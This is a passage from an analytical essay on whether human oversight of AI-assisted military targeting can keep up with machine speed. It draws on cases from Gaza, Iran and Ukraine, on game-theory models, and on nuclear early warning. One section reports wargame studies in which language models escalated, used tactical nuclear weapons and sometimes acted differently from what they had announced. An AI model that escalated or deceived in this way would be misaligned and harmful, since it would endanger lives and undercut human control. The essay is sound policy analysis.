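A person with too many decisions to make is at best on the loop, even if the official procedure still puts him in the loop. Hill and Gerras conclude that AI systems able to make lethal decisions without people are probably inevitable.

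The psychology is plausible, but they offer little evidence from war beyond quotations from two users of an Israeli targeting system. They also assume that nobody can slow the rate at which decisions arrive. That is true when drones are incoming, but in a bombing campaign the attacker sets the rate.

### Lavender and the 20-second review

*'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024) reports that the Israeli system of that name marked tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspects for assassination, with little human oversight. According to a summary by Fortune (2024), it scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 by how many supposed characteristics of a militant they matched, and its list reached as many as 37,000 people. Unnamed intelligence officers told Abraham that the army knew the system was only 90% accurate, and that they spent seconds on each name, mostly confirming that it belonged to a man.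 +972 Magazine, which published the investigation, gives the time as 20 seconds. Fortune could not verify the claims.

The Israeli military disputes most of this. Its statement, published in The Guardian as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), says Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people whom the army may attack. It says that directives require analysts to examine each target independently, and that procedures require them to assess the expected civilian harm separately for each one. Elliott (2024), in *Expedient or Reckless?*, notes that the military had not explicitly denied the 20-second claim. The statement mostly describes what the rules require, while the officers describe what they say they did, so the two accounts contradict each other less than they first appear to.

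If the officers are right, this is clearly deference, but it is much less clear that overload caused it. Hill and Gerras quote one officer who said he spent 20 seconds on each target and did dozens a day. Four dozen would have taken 16 minutes, and in an eight-hour shift he could have given each one 10 minutes. He may have had plenty of other work, but the number of targets alone doesn't explain his haste.

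Reviewing all 37,000 names on the list for 10 minutes each would take about 6,200 person-hours, or eight working days for 100 analysts. The extra time could have mattered a great deal. If 10% of the people on the list didn't belong there, 3,700 people were listed by mistake. Confirming that a target was male would have caught very few of them, since most were presumably men.

RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* suggests that such hurried reviews came from automation bias, fatigue, and pressure to produce many targets. The pressure was probably the largest factor. In +972 Magazine's *Uncovering the inner workings of an AI genocide*, Abraham says a source told him that quantity took precedence over quality. He also says that anyone who scored above a chosen threshold could be bombed once located, without further authorization. Choosing that threshold in effect decided about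 tens of thousands of people at once.

Elliott relays reports that the intelligence unit in charge of Lavender also loosened its search criteria in the first weeks of the war. Hill and Gerras expected overwhelmed officers to change the settings to shorten their queue. If the reports are accurate, the organization instead changed them in a way that made the queue longer.

Elliott made his own estimate of the workload of the army's lawyers. The Israeli Air Force announced that it had struck 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours, or 36 an hour. An Israeli academic had estimated that at most about 50 lawyers served in rotation, so Elliott guessed that ten were reviewing targets at any time. He found it implausible that they could do so diligently. By his figures, each target would get nearly 17 minutes of one lawyer's time. That might be enough for a rocket launcher in a field if analysts had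 already examined the target, but it is probably not enough for an apartment building, where somebody has to find out who is living there now. If every review took an hour, ten lawyers would fall behind by 26 targets an hour.

Cox, a former military lawyer who replied to Elliott, objected that not every target file needs a lawyer. He had reviewed thousands himself and had sometimes prevented civilian deaths, but he considered reviewing every file a best practice for when staffing allows. He also thought Elliott trusted unnamed sources too much. So the estimate shows how thinly the lawyers would have been spread, but not that anyone skipped a legally required step.

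### A thousand targets on the first day

The American campaign against Iran, which began on February 28, 2026, involved even more targets per day at the start. American planners used the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that grew out of Project Maven, the drone-imagery program. It puts intelligence from many sources on one map, marks possible targets, and suggests which aircraft or missile could strike them. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that the system helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what was possible before.

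By March 11 the count was above 5,500, according to Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of CENTCOM. He said AI had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds, but that people would always make the final decision to shoot (DefenseScoop). *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites a later White House count of more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day, or a third of the opening rate. The White House said all were legitimate military targets, but Klare notes that news media reported destroyed civilian facilities.

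How many people checked these targets and how long they took is not public. The best-known staffing figure comes from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), which reports that in exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 soldiers of the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the output of a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 people in the 2003 Iraq war. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) repeats the comparison, but output is little evidence of how well anyone checked the targets. The 2024 report also gives a goal of 1,000 tactical decisions an hour, according to Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*. Twenty people sharing those equally would have 72 seconds for each, though many tactical decisions are not about whom to attack.

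Faster software can also leave more time for judgment. Drew Cukor, Project Maven's founding director, told an interviewer that before such tools, analysts spent about 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analyzing it. If software cut collection to half their time, they would have nearly 17 times as long for analysis, and could give each target more attention than before even with ten times as many targets. Cukor has a reason to praise the program, and his percentages are offhand. But the calculation shows that analysts can handle more targets without giving each one less thought, provided that commanders don't use all the added time for still more targets.

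On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, according to The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound, and the main American targeting database still listed it as a Revolutionary Guard facility. By about 2017, satellite images had shown that the school had separate walls and entrances. An analyst recorded changes at the site in 2019, but in a system that wasn't connected to the database.

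These details come from a Bloomberg investigation in September 2026, which cited more than two dozen current and former officials. The Pentagon has not released its inquiry, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*. Officials told Bloomberg that the administration's order for an overwhelming opening assault had left less time to finalize targets, and that cuts in civilian-protection staff had contributed. Some people at CENTCOM had expected Maven to flag outdated or contradictory intelligence. Palantir said that it "is not responsible for the underlying data" and that nothing showed its software was at fault, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. In March, officials had told the New York Times that new technology was an unlikely cause.

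Both accounts can be partly right. People let the record go out of date, and others later assumed that a machine would detect the error. That assumption is a kind of deference, but the enemy did not force anyone to hurry. Checking 1,000 sites against recent images, at an hour each, would take 25 analysts a 40-hour week. The United States could have scheduled that week, because it chose when to start the war and how much to hit on the first day.

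### Ukraine's operators

To one developer of drones in Ukraine, the bombing of the Minab school showed a risk already known from fighting with weapons that work partly on their own, according to *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026). The war in Ukraine is closer to a peer conflict than those in Gaza or Iran, because Russia can seriously harm the people making the decisions.

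An opinion article in The Cipher Brief describes two Ukrainian systems that handle large numbers of targets in opposite ways. Avengers, a platform that searches drone and camera video, can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week, but people still validate the targets and decide which ones to hit with scarce munitions. Octopus, an interceptor drone, can destroy an incoming Russian drone without anyone approving that intercept. The article argues that requiring approval for each intercept during a saturation attack could lead to more deaths than it prevents, which fits the example of the forty drones.

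The article raises the fear that exhausted analysts will rubber-stamp what Avengers finds. This is reasonable, but the article gives no review times or error rates to support it. Not every identification leads to an attack, either. The same truck may be identified many times, and because Ukraine lacks the munitions to strike everything it sees, someone has to choose the targets.

One brigade reportedly lost up to 70% of its drone operators in a single week, and frontline units have 50 to 60% of the people they should have. If ten reviewers had a comfortable load of 0.6 and seven of them were killed or wounded, the load on the other three would rise to 2. A peacetime staffing plan for a peer conflict has to allow for such losses, which are also a strong reason to put reviewers far from the front, as long as their communications hold.

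### The DASH experiments

If machines do the planning, fewer people may be enough. The US Air Force tested this in 2025 in experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). It gave simulated problems to battle managers, who match aircraft and weapons to targets, and compared their plans with those of software from several companies.

After the second experiment, the Air Force reported that the software made recommendations in less than ten seconds and produced 30 times as many options as people working alone. After the third, it reported that people took about 19 minutes and that 48% of their plans were viable, compared with 97% for the best software. Major General Robert Claude, a Space Force officer involved in the work, had been more guarded in September 2025, when he said that the machines were faster and offered more plans but that not all of the plans would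 work.

These are the Air Force's own figures, and the 97% is for the best program. Still, they are the strongest evidence here for Hill and Gerras's view that people are the slow part of the system, and perhaps not the more accurate part. A plan counts as viable if it can work with the available aircraft, fuel and weapons, even if its target is a school.

More options also mean more to check. An officer who used to choose among three plans might now receive 90, and reading them at a minute each would take an hour and a half. He will more likely look at the first few, which makes the software's ranking the most important decision. Spotting the bad plans among them is a different skill from writing good ones, and the published percentages don't measure it.

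### More reviewers, better sorting, fewer targets

The obvious remedy is to hire more people. At 10 minutes per item, the volumes above would need this many reviewers on duty at once, with no allowance for breaks or sudden peaks:

| Volume | Source | Reviewers on duty |
|---|---|---|
| Gaza, 3,600 targets in 100 hours | Israeli Air Force, in Elliott | 6 |
| Iran, 1,000 targets in 24 hours | CSIS | 7 |
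| Iran, 13,000 targets in 38 days | White House, in Klare | 3 |
| Ukraine, 12,000 identified assets a week | The Cipher Brief | 12 |
| US Army goal, 1,000 decisions an hour | Probasco | 167 |

Apart from the last row, these are small numbers for a military at war. Ten minutes per decision is a round figure, and at an hour each the numbers would be six times as large. But reviewers are hard to supply because they need training, access to secret intelligence and enough standing to refuse a general. A strike can also raise more than one question. Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, explains that under British doctrine a legal adviser considers whether a strike would be lawful and a policy adviser considers whether it would be wise. A lawful strike may still drive away an ally, and no fixed rule settles that. Summers thinks today's oversight can't keep up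 with machine-speed targeting, and he wants governments to redesign it rather than abandon it.

Sorting targets by risk makes better use of the same people. Suppose 800 of 1,000 targets are isolated radars and bunkers that need 2 minutes each, and the other 200 are near civilians and need 40 minutes each. The total is 160 hours, slightly less than giving every target 10 minutes. But the sorting relies on the database being right. The Minab school would probably have been among the 2-minute targets, because the database listed it as a Revolutionary Guard facility.

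One safeguard is to give a random tenth of the quick pile the full 40 minutes, which takes 53 more hours. If eight of the 800 records were badly wrong, the staff would find at least one of them 57% of the time. They would then know the pile wasn't safe, but most of the errors would still get through.

Software can also help with the checking. After Minab, Palantir built tools to re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed, according to a source cited by Hindustan Times. The Decoder relays a report that Palantir's system already recommends weapons and uses automated reasoning to evaluate the legal grounds for a strike. If all these results rest on the same wrong record, their agreement is no reassurance, as with repeated looks at one faulty transponder query. The checking tools therefore need sources that the original recommendation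 didn't use.

The last remedy is to generate fewer targets. *Governing Acceleration*, an Oxford undergraduate's essay in the Oxford Political Review, proposes deliberate delays for high-risk decisions, mandatory human review at points of escalation, and independent teams to challenge the software's recommendations. It acknowledges that political leaders would have to accept the disadvantages of going slower.

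If five reviewers each take 10 minutes per target and every strike needs their approval, they clear 30 targets an hour, so 1,000 targets take about 33 hours instead of 24. American commanders value speed because it keeps Iran from rebuilding what they have just destroyed, and some targets can't be left for nine hours. A commander could send those to the reviewers first and leave for later buildings like the one in Minab, which had been in the same place for years.

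## Whether the side that keeps humans in the decision loses

The United States could have spent nine more hours reviewing its opening targets in Iran because Iran had little chance of destroying the headquarters doing the review. An enemy of comparable strength might use those hours to strike first. So the argument's third premise, that a side that waits for human judgment loses to one that doesn't, applies mostly to wars between equal powers.

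Robert Work, deputy secretary of defense under Presidents Obama and Trump, asked how the United States should respond if its competitors "go to Terminators" and the machines' decisions are bad but faster. Paul Scharre quoted the question in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organization.

### The case for removing the person

The argument starts from Boyd's cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. By the time the slower side decides, the faster side has moved, and the decision fits a situation that no longer exists. Software has already made the first two steps much shorter, so the person's decision takes up a growing share of the cycle.

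A 2026 opinion article in The Cipher Brief argues that human review "can be both a safeguard and a structural disadvantage" against an enemy that lets machines act alone. Its author still wants people to make most military decisions.

The article's evidence is mostly about computer networks. An industry tracker, the Zero Day Clock, measures the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first attack that exploits it. The average fell to a year around 2021, a month in 2025 and a day in 2026, and is projected to reach an hour by the end of 2026 and a minute by 2028. If a person takes 30 minutes to approve a software repair, the approval takes 2% of a one-day window, half of a one-hour window, and thirty times the length of a one-minute window. If the projections hold, approving each repair by hand will go from a minor delay to too slow to be useful in about two years. However,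 administrators can usually undo a bad repair, and it rarely kills anyone. The article also distinguishes reversible from irreversible actions, and describes the case for autonomy as much harder to make for lethal strikes.

Simulated air combat offers some evidence from a task closer to killing. The Lowy Institute's *Speed over judgement is winning the AI arms race* (2026) mentions simulated dogfights in which AI programs flew maneuvers that a pilot's body could not withstand. In the best-known trial, which the Pentagon's research agency DARPA held in August 2020, a program beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0. The program always knew exactly where its opponent was, which no real sensor guarantees, but the result still suggests that humans may lose at tasks that depend on reaction time.

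Work's question is harder because his machines decide badly. Suppose two missile batteries duel, taking turns until one is destroyed. The automated battery always fires first but hits only 40% of the time because it often picks a decoy. The battery with a human crew fires second, if it still exists, and hits 90% of the time. The automated side's chance of winning is

0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.9) = 0.43

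so the slower side wins more often. If the automated battery is fast enough to fire twice before each reply, its chance rises to 0.66. The answer to Work therefore depends on how many extra shots the speed buys and how bad the decisions are. The duel also ignores everyone except the two batteries. A machine that fires at a bus loses one missile in this model.

Work's answer changed. As deputy secretary he said, according to the NZ Herald, "We will not delegate lethal authority to a machine to make a decision." He made an exception for events too fast for people to react to. He also thought authoritarian governments might be keener on autonomous weapons because they concentrate power in a few leaders. After leaving office he told the Center for Public Integrity that no human can keep up at machine speed, "so you've got to delegate to machines." The two statements are compatible if only a small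 part of war moves that fast, but he didn't say how large he thought that part was.

### The choice as a game

Suppose two equal states each decide whether to keep human approval or remove it. Four quantities determine what each should do:

- *g* is what a state gains if it alone removes approval and becomes the faster side.
- *l* is what it loses if it alone keeps approval.
- *c* is the cost of the extra mistakes its own machines make, such as shooting down its own aircraft or killing civilians.
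- *x* is the further cost to each state if both remove approval and their machines escalate a fight that neither government wanted.

If both states keep human approval, each scores zero. If only one removes it, that state scores g − c and the other scores −l. If both remove it, each scores −(c + x).

Removing approval is the better reply to an enemy who keeps it if g is greater than c. It is the better reply to an enemy who removes it if l is greater than c + x. Only if both conditions hold is removal the dominant choice, meaning the best one whatever the enemy does. These invented numbers give one example of each possibility:

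| g | l | c | x | If the enemy keeps approval | If the enemy removes it | Type of game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 2 | 1 | remove | remove | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| 5 | 5 | 2 | 6 | remove | keep | Chicken |
| 5 | 10 | 6 | 1 | keep | remove | Stag Hunt |
| 5 | 5 | 6 | 1 | keep | keep | no dilemma |

People who believe that competition will force humans out of the decision usually have the first row in mind. Both states remove human approval and score −3, although both would have scored zero by keeping it. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, includes a Prisoner's Dilemma in which a defense minister and his rival must each choose between limiting autonomous weapons and deploying them quickly. Grok 4.1 Fast chose fast deployment and Claude Opus 4.5 chose limits. The benchmark sets the payoffs, so neither answer is evidence about whether real states face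 them.

In the third row, a state prefers to keep human approval if it trusts the enemy to do the same. If q is the probability that the enemy has removed approval, keeping it scores −10q on average and removing it scores −1 − 6q, so removal is better once q passes 0.25. A state can therefore abandon approval even if it thinks the enemy has probably kept it. Its suspicion is also hard to dispel, because a weapon looks the same whether approval is switched on or off.

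A government doesn't have to make the same choice for every weapon. For a gun that shoots down missiles heading for a ship, l is the loss of the ship, while c is usually small and x is close to zero because destroying an incoming missile gives the enemy little new reason to escalate. Removing the human is then the dominant choice and does little harm. For a strike on a command post inside the enemy's country, c and x may be enormous, and g depends on how long approval takes.

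### How much time approval takes

If a kill chain lasts T seconds and human approval takes h of them, removing the approval shortens the chain by the fraction h/T. The fraction is 2.5% for a 20-minute chain with 30 seconds of approval, and 50% for a 20-second chain with 10 seconds of approval.

The two chain lengths come from the US Army. Breaking Defense reported that General Mike Murray, then head of Army Futures Command, said on a webcast that taking "tens of minutes" to hit a target was probably acceptable against an enemy like Iraq but would not be against Russia or China. At Project Convergence, an exercise in the Arizona desert in September 2020, officials claimed to have cut the time between collecting sensor data and ordering a weapon to fire from 20 minutes to 20 seconds.

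They did this with people still approving each attack. According to C4ISRNET's *The Army just conducted a massive test of its battlefield artificial intelligence* (2020), satellites photographed the ground, a program called Prometheus picked out targets, and another called FIRESTORM recommended a weapon for each. Operators then accepted the recommendation with a few clicks. Almost all the time saved came from work people used to do before and after the decision, such as passing coordinates along and telephoning each other to avoid firing twice at one target. The Army didn't publish how long the approvals took, so the 10 seconds in the example is a guess. The 20 seconds depended on a good network, and Janes reported a series of misfires during the exercise and questions about whether the network was the single point of failure.

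The 20 seconds also leaves out the shell's flight, because the count stopped at the order to fire. In the first engagement, a cannon fired at a target 40 km away, and the shell's flight took longer than the steps from identifying the target to sending the order. If the shell flew for 90 seconds, it arrived 110 seconds after the target was identified, and removing a 10-second approval would have cut that time by 9%.

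| Task | Total time | Approval | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strike on a bridge, planned for three days | 72 h | 1 h | 1.4% |
| Strike on a mobile launcher, slow network | 20 min | 30 s | 2.5% |
| Long-range artillery, until the shell lands | 110 s | 10 s | 9% |
| Long-range artillery, until the order to fire | 20 s | 10 s | 50% |
| Ship against a supersonic sea-skimmer | 15 s | 10 s | 67% |

Most deliberate attacks resemble the first three rows. The last two rows resemble close-in missile defense, some air combat, and much of electronic warfare, in which jammers and radars change frequency many times a second.

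Even a large share matters only if the saved seconds change the result. Suppose an enemy gun fires and drives away three minutes later. The shell lands after 110 seconds with human approval and after 100 without it, so it hits the gun either way, and the officer could have taken 80 seconds to decide instead of 10. Removing him would make a difference only against a gun that leaves between 100 and 110 seconds after it is detected. Some guns will do so in a long war, and a commander might lose soldiers to them, but the advantage is much smaller than one would expect from the 50%.

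Speed is also only part of what decides a war. In *Future of Warfare*, his testimony to the Senate Armed Services Committee, Scharre (2015) named six contests that would shape future wars, including those between speed of action and speed of decision, hiding and finding, and understanding and confusion. An enemy who can't match a machine's speed can still deceive it with decoys, and a machine that fires at each one will run out of ammunition sooner than a crew that takes longer to decide.

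### Jamming removes the person at any speed

A remotely piloted aircraft needs a radio link to its pilot. Scharre (2018), presenting *Army of None*, called this link the fragile part of such systems, because an enemy who jams it cuts the human out. Russia was already jamming American drones over Syria. Jamming can keep a human from making the decision even when there is plenty of time for it, for example when the aircraft has hours of fuel left and is circling over a stationary target.

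A drone's programmers have to decide beforehand what it will do if it loses contact with its operator. It could fly home or go on taking pictures. It could also attack targets that a person had already chosen, as a cruise missile does, or attack something new, such as a mobile missile launcher that nobody knew was there. The drone chooses the target itself only in the last case.

Ukraine has been the main test. Work (2015), in *Remarks by Defense Deputy Secretary Robert Work*, described Russian jamming that made Ukrainian drones fall out of the sky, and concentrated artillery fire that hit Ukrainian commanders within minutes of using their radios. The artillery threat is also a reason for autonomy, because an operator who transmits continuously to his drone may be giving away his position.

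Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds at RUSI estimated that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month by 2023. Russian electronic warfare was a major cause. Ukrainian engineers responded with software that takes over when the link fails near the target. Typically the pilot marks a vehicle on his screen while he still has a picture, and the drone steers itself for the last stretch. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS reported in 2025 that this autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that reached their targets from 10–20% to around 70–80%. An increase from 15% to 75% cuts the average number of drones a unit needs for each hit from nearly seven to fewer than two.

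That is a far larger gain than removing a 30-second approval from a 20-minute chain, and the person still chose the target. But he can no longer stop the attack in the last seconds, when he might have seen a civilian get out of the vehicle. Both armies have also found a way around jamming without autonomy, by using drones that trail a thin optical fiber back to the pilot. The fiber adds weight, can snag or break, and limits the drone's range. It won't work for an aircraft hundreds of kilometers behind enemy lines, where the pressure from jamming is probably strongest.

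### When two fast systems meet

The cost *x* in the game is the hardest to estimate, because two armies have never fought a large battle with both sides' weapons fully autonomous. People who worry about it usually point to the stock market. In the flash crash of May 6, 2010, American share prices fell by nearly 10% within minutes and then mostly recovered.

American regulators reconstructed the May 2010 flash crash in a joint report that September. An investor's program had begun selling 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, at a pace tied to trading volume and regardless of price. High-speed traders bought some of these and passed them back and forth among themselves. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster. In one 14-second stretch, the high-speed traders bought and sold more than 27,000 contracts while keeping almost none. The result was a crash that none of the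 programs' owners intended, even though each program worked as planned.

Suppose each side's system answers an attack with 20% more force than it received. After ten exchanges, the force has grown about sixfold. If commanders take an hour to approve each reply, that takes ten hours, during which the two governments might telephone each other. At one minute per reply, it takes ten minutes. If each system instead answers with 20% less force, the force falls to about a tenth after ten exchanges, and faster replies end the fight sooner. Speed gives governments less time to discover that their systems are escalating, though it doesn't itself cause the escalation.

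The analogy has limits. The crash stopped when the futures exchange automatically halted trading for five seconds, but no one can halt both sides in a war. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that he knew of no good way to call a timeout. The exchanges also canceled thousands of trades at absurd prices afterwards, whereas a missile strike can't be undone. Other differences make war safer than the market. Missiles take minutes to fly and launchers run out of them, so the two sides in a physical battle can't act and react thousands of times in a few seconds. Fights between cyber weapons or jammers resemble the market more closely.

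In his 2015 testimony, Scharre suggested "human circuit breakers," people who could halt an autonomous system that had failed or been hacked, even if this caused some delay. A machine triggered the five-second halt in 2010. A military could likewise program its own weapons to pause after a set number of shots, but the enemy's weapons would keep firing during the pause.

A state might even want its enemy to know that nobody can stop its weapons. Michael Horowitz imagined a version of the 1962 Cuban missile crisis in which the American ships blockading the island fire automatically at any Soviet ship that crosses the line, as the Lowy Institute recounts. This is like a driver in a game of Chicken throwing his steering wheel out of the window. If Moscow believed it, responsibility for a war would fall on the Soviet captains, who would be more likely to turn back. But Horowitz doubted that Washington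 could prove its ships really were autonomous. The Soviets might think it was bluffing, and a malfunction could start the war anyway. Scharre also objected to automating such a crisis, because officers can follow an order as vague as "defend yourself, but don't start a war." It is uncertain whether today's AI models could follow it as well.

### False alarms and nuclear warning

On September 26, 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker near Moscow when the Soviet satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched a missile, followed by four more. Petrov distrusted the satellites, which were new, and thought a real American attack would involve far more than five missiles. He called the radar stations, which had detected nothing, and told his superiors that the system was malfunctioning. He later put the odds that the alarm was real at 50/50. Investigators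 concluded that the satellites had registered sunlight reflecting off high clouds as rocket flames.

Two of Petrov's three reasons came from outside the warning system. A program set to launch on five detections would have launched. A better program could have been designed to discount small attacks and wait for radar, so the case doesn't show that only a human could have got it right. Still, much depended on someone having thought of those reasons, and on Petrov having enough time to pick up a telephone.

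Supporters of AI in early warning say it would provide more of those minutes by processing the sensor data faster. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, call this an illusion. In their view, officers would have to spend whatever time they saved on checking the machine. They give three reasons:

- A high accuracy rate in tests doesn't tell anyone whether this particular alarm is real.
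- AI systems sometimes make mistakes that a person looking at the same picture would never make.
- It is often impossible to see why the system reached its conclusion.

The rarity of nuclear attack strengthens the first reason, because most alarms from even an excellent system would be false. If a system raises a false alarm once in ten years and a real attack comes once in a thousand years, about 99% of its alarms are false. The frequency of nuclear attack is a guess, but as long as it is very low, officers would have to check every alarm.

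Officers also have to check alarms from the existing systems, as Petrov did, so whether the president gains time depends on how much extra checking the AI requires. If it cuts processing from three minutes to one but adds three minutes of checking, he loses a minute. If the officers would have made the same call to the same radar stations anyway, he gains two. Amoroso and colleagues have therefore shown that the gain is uncertain, which is less than they claim but still a good reason not to count on it. Scharre thinks there is a legitimate case for using AI here, but he worries a good deal about how it could go wrong.

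Faster conventional war could also shorten the time for nuclear decisions. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) describes how, if a state fears that an enemy with faster forces could destroy its nuclear weapons before it can respond, it may automate more of the launch process, keep its weapons on higher alert, or let field commanders fire them. The faster side would then have an advantage in conventional battles, but its enemy might start a nuclear war by mistake.

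*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) doubts that every nuclear power would keep people in launch decisions, even though several have given assurances that they would. The paper suggests that automation could appeal to weaker states that are losing ground, and cites the Soviet "dead hand" as a precedent. The precedent is mixed, because Soviet designers considered a fully automatic system and rejected it, according to David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009). The system they built, Perimeter, left the final launch to a few officers in a deep bunker, who could act only if the leadership had given permission, they had lost contact with the leadership, and sensors had detected nuclear explosions.

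Perimeter may also have reduced the need to launch quickly. A leader who is confident that his country will retaliate even after his death doesn't have to launch on a doubtful warning. Missile submarines give the same confidence with human crews aboard. A government that wants to give its leaders more time will probably do better by making it safe for them to wait than by processing the alarm faster.

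### What war games have found

RAND researchers ran a war game about a future crisis in East Asia in which players could choose how autonomous their forces were. In *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), they reported that some players switched systems to more autonomous settings to show resolve, and that the systems' speed led to escalation nobody had intended. This fits the worry about the flash crash. However, the outcome of such a game depends heavily on its players and on what its umpires think machines would do, so the game can reveal a danger but can't measure how likely it is.

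*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024) describes a simulation in which AI models governed eight fictional nations, with the same model running all eight in a given game. On each turn, a nation could choose actions ranging from disarmament to nuclear attack. All five models tended to build up their militaries in every scenario, even though disarming improved a nation's political stability and influence. A few games ended with a nuclear strike that the model justified as a way to end the conflict. The models date from 2023 and are far weaker than current ones.

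Kenneth Payne of King's College London used newer models in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played against one another as rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, a model announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and none ever gave in. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in games with no fixed end but much more aggressive in games with a deadline.

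These studies had no human players for comparison, so they cannot show that machines are more warlike than people. Max Lamparth and colleagues (2024) made that comparison in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. They found that the choices of 214 national security experts and those of AI-simulated teams overlapped a good deal, though the AI teams could be more aggressive and changed their behavior with details of the scenario. The experts were also playing a game, with no lives at stake.

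These simulations are about presidents and cabinets, and they proceed in turns, so a model that answers in two seconds gets no advantage over one that takes an hour. They therefore offer no evidence about whether the slower side loses. To test that, a military would have to give two equal forces the same sensors and weapons, require human approval on one side only, and vary how long approval takes. It would also have to count the civilians and friendly aircraft each side hit.

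### What China and Russia say about human control

Robert Work expected that authoritarian governments might hand more decisions to machines, but China's official statements, at least, oppose this. In a 2021 position paper for the United Nations, the Chinese government called for weapons to remain under human control and for people to be able to stop them at any time. In 2024, it agreed with the United States that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

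In 2018 China supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but it defined them very narrowly. A weapon counts only if it operates without any human intervention during its whole task, cannot be stopped once started, kills indiscriminately, and can learn beyond what its makers expected. Few militaries would want such a weapon. China could accept the ban and still field every system that worries the Pentagon, including one that picks its own targets but can be switched off.

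Chinese military writers are divided, as Kania found in 2017. For *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reviewed dozens of Chinese journal articles on military AI. He found defense experts worried about poor data, vulnerable networks and whether commanders could trust the systems. American officers have much the same worries. The Chinese experts' concerns give little reason to think China plans to remove people from the decision, though it could overcome these obstacles or ignore them.

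Russia has been more openly interested in autonomy. Work quoted General Valery Gerasimov, the chief of the Russian general staff, as saying that fully roboticized units might soon be possible. Scharre reported that the Russians imagined such units operating independently, but he thought it was unclear what they meant by this. In UN talks, Russian diplomats accept that people should keep control of weapons but insist that each state decide for itself how. Russia opposes a new treaty and voted against General Assembly resolutions on autonomous weapons in 2023 and 2024.

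None of this shows what either army would do if it were losing a war. But neither government has announced that it will drop human control, and anyone who treats it as settled that either will is guessing at q.

### The Pentagon's 2026 strategy

Scharre pointed out to 80,000 Hours that official US policy doesn't require humans in the loop, though senior officers often promise to keep them there. People in Beijing or Moscow might not expect this. On January 9, Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy setting out the current priorities of the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Pentagon. He describes military AI as a race in which "speed wins" and tells the department to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (Department of War, 2026).

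The speed here is mostly the speed of adopting AI. Hegseth ordered that the newest commercial models reach the armed forces within 30 days of public release, and that officials measure how quickly each project deploys. He set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive requirements not set by statute, and he lists testing and certification among the things that slow the department down. AI contracts must allow "any lawful use," the clause that Anthropic refused.

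One of his seven leading projects, Agent Network, is to develop AI agents for battle management "from campaign planning to kill chain execution." That could mean anything from drafting plans to choosing targets. The unclassified text doesn't mention human approval of attacks. Directive 3000.09, which sets rules for testing and reviewing autonomous weapons, is department policy, not a statute, and the strategy doesn't specify whether the new board could waive those rules.

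The strategy gives no calculation or evidence for the claim that slowness is the greater risk. The claim may well be right for missile defense. For other weapons, quicker adoption can work against the aim, because an untested system will probably make more mistakes, which raises *c* in the game and makes removing human approval a worse choice. Chinese and Russian planners can also read the strategy. In the Stag Hunt above, if they think there is more than a 25% chance that the Americans are about to take people out of the kill chain, that is enough for them to do it first.

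## Whether moral judgment can be traded against speed

The games in which two states chose whether to keep human approval gave each state a single score. Military advantage raised the score and mistaken killings lowered it, as if both could be measured in the same units. Anyone who speaks of balancing moral judgment against speed assumes something similar, because balancing two goods means giving up some of one for enough of the other, which requires at least a rough rate of exchange. Without one, it is hard to identify the best available compromise, which is the more modest of the two meanings of "perfect balance."

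### What goes on the scale

Speed is easier to weigh than moral judgment because few people value it for itself. Five seconds matter if they save a ship. Moral judgment might also matter only because it prevents wrongful deaths, and both would then be valued for the lives they save. But an attacker might instead owe human judgment to anyone he is about to kill, however the attack turns out.

Some invented numbers show the difference. A battery carries out 100 engagements, and officers review each one for a set time. Longer reviews catch more mistakes but let more enemy weapons through. The last column is for a better machine, which makes a fifth as many mistakes before review.

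| Review time | Deaths from mistaken shots | Deaths from delay | Total | Total with the better machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 0 | 20 | 4 |
| 10 s | 12 | 2 | 14 | 4.4 |
| 30 s | 6 | 6 | 12 | 7.2 |
| 60 s | 4 | 14 | 18 | 14.8 |

If only the number of deaths matters, officers should take 30 seconds to review each attack with the first machine and skip the review with the better one. If a person has to judge every attack, the best review time with the better machine is 10 seconds, which results in 0.4 more deaths per 100 engagements than skipping the review.

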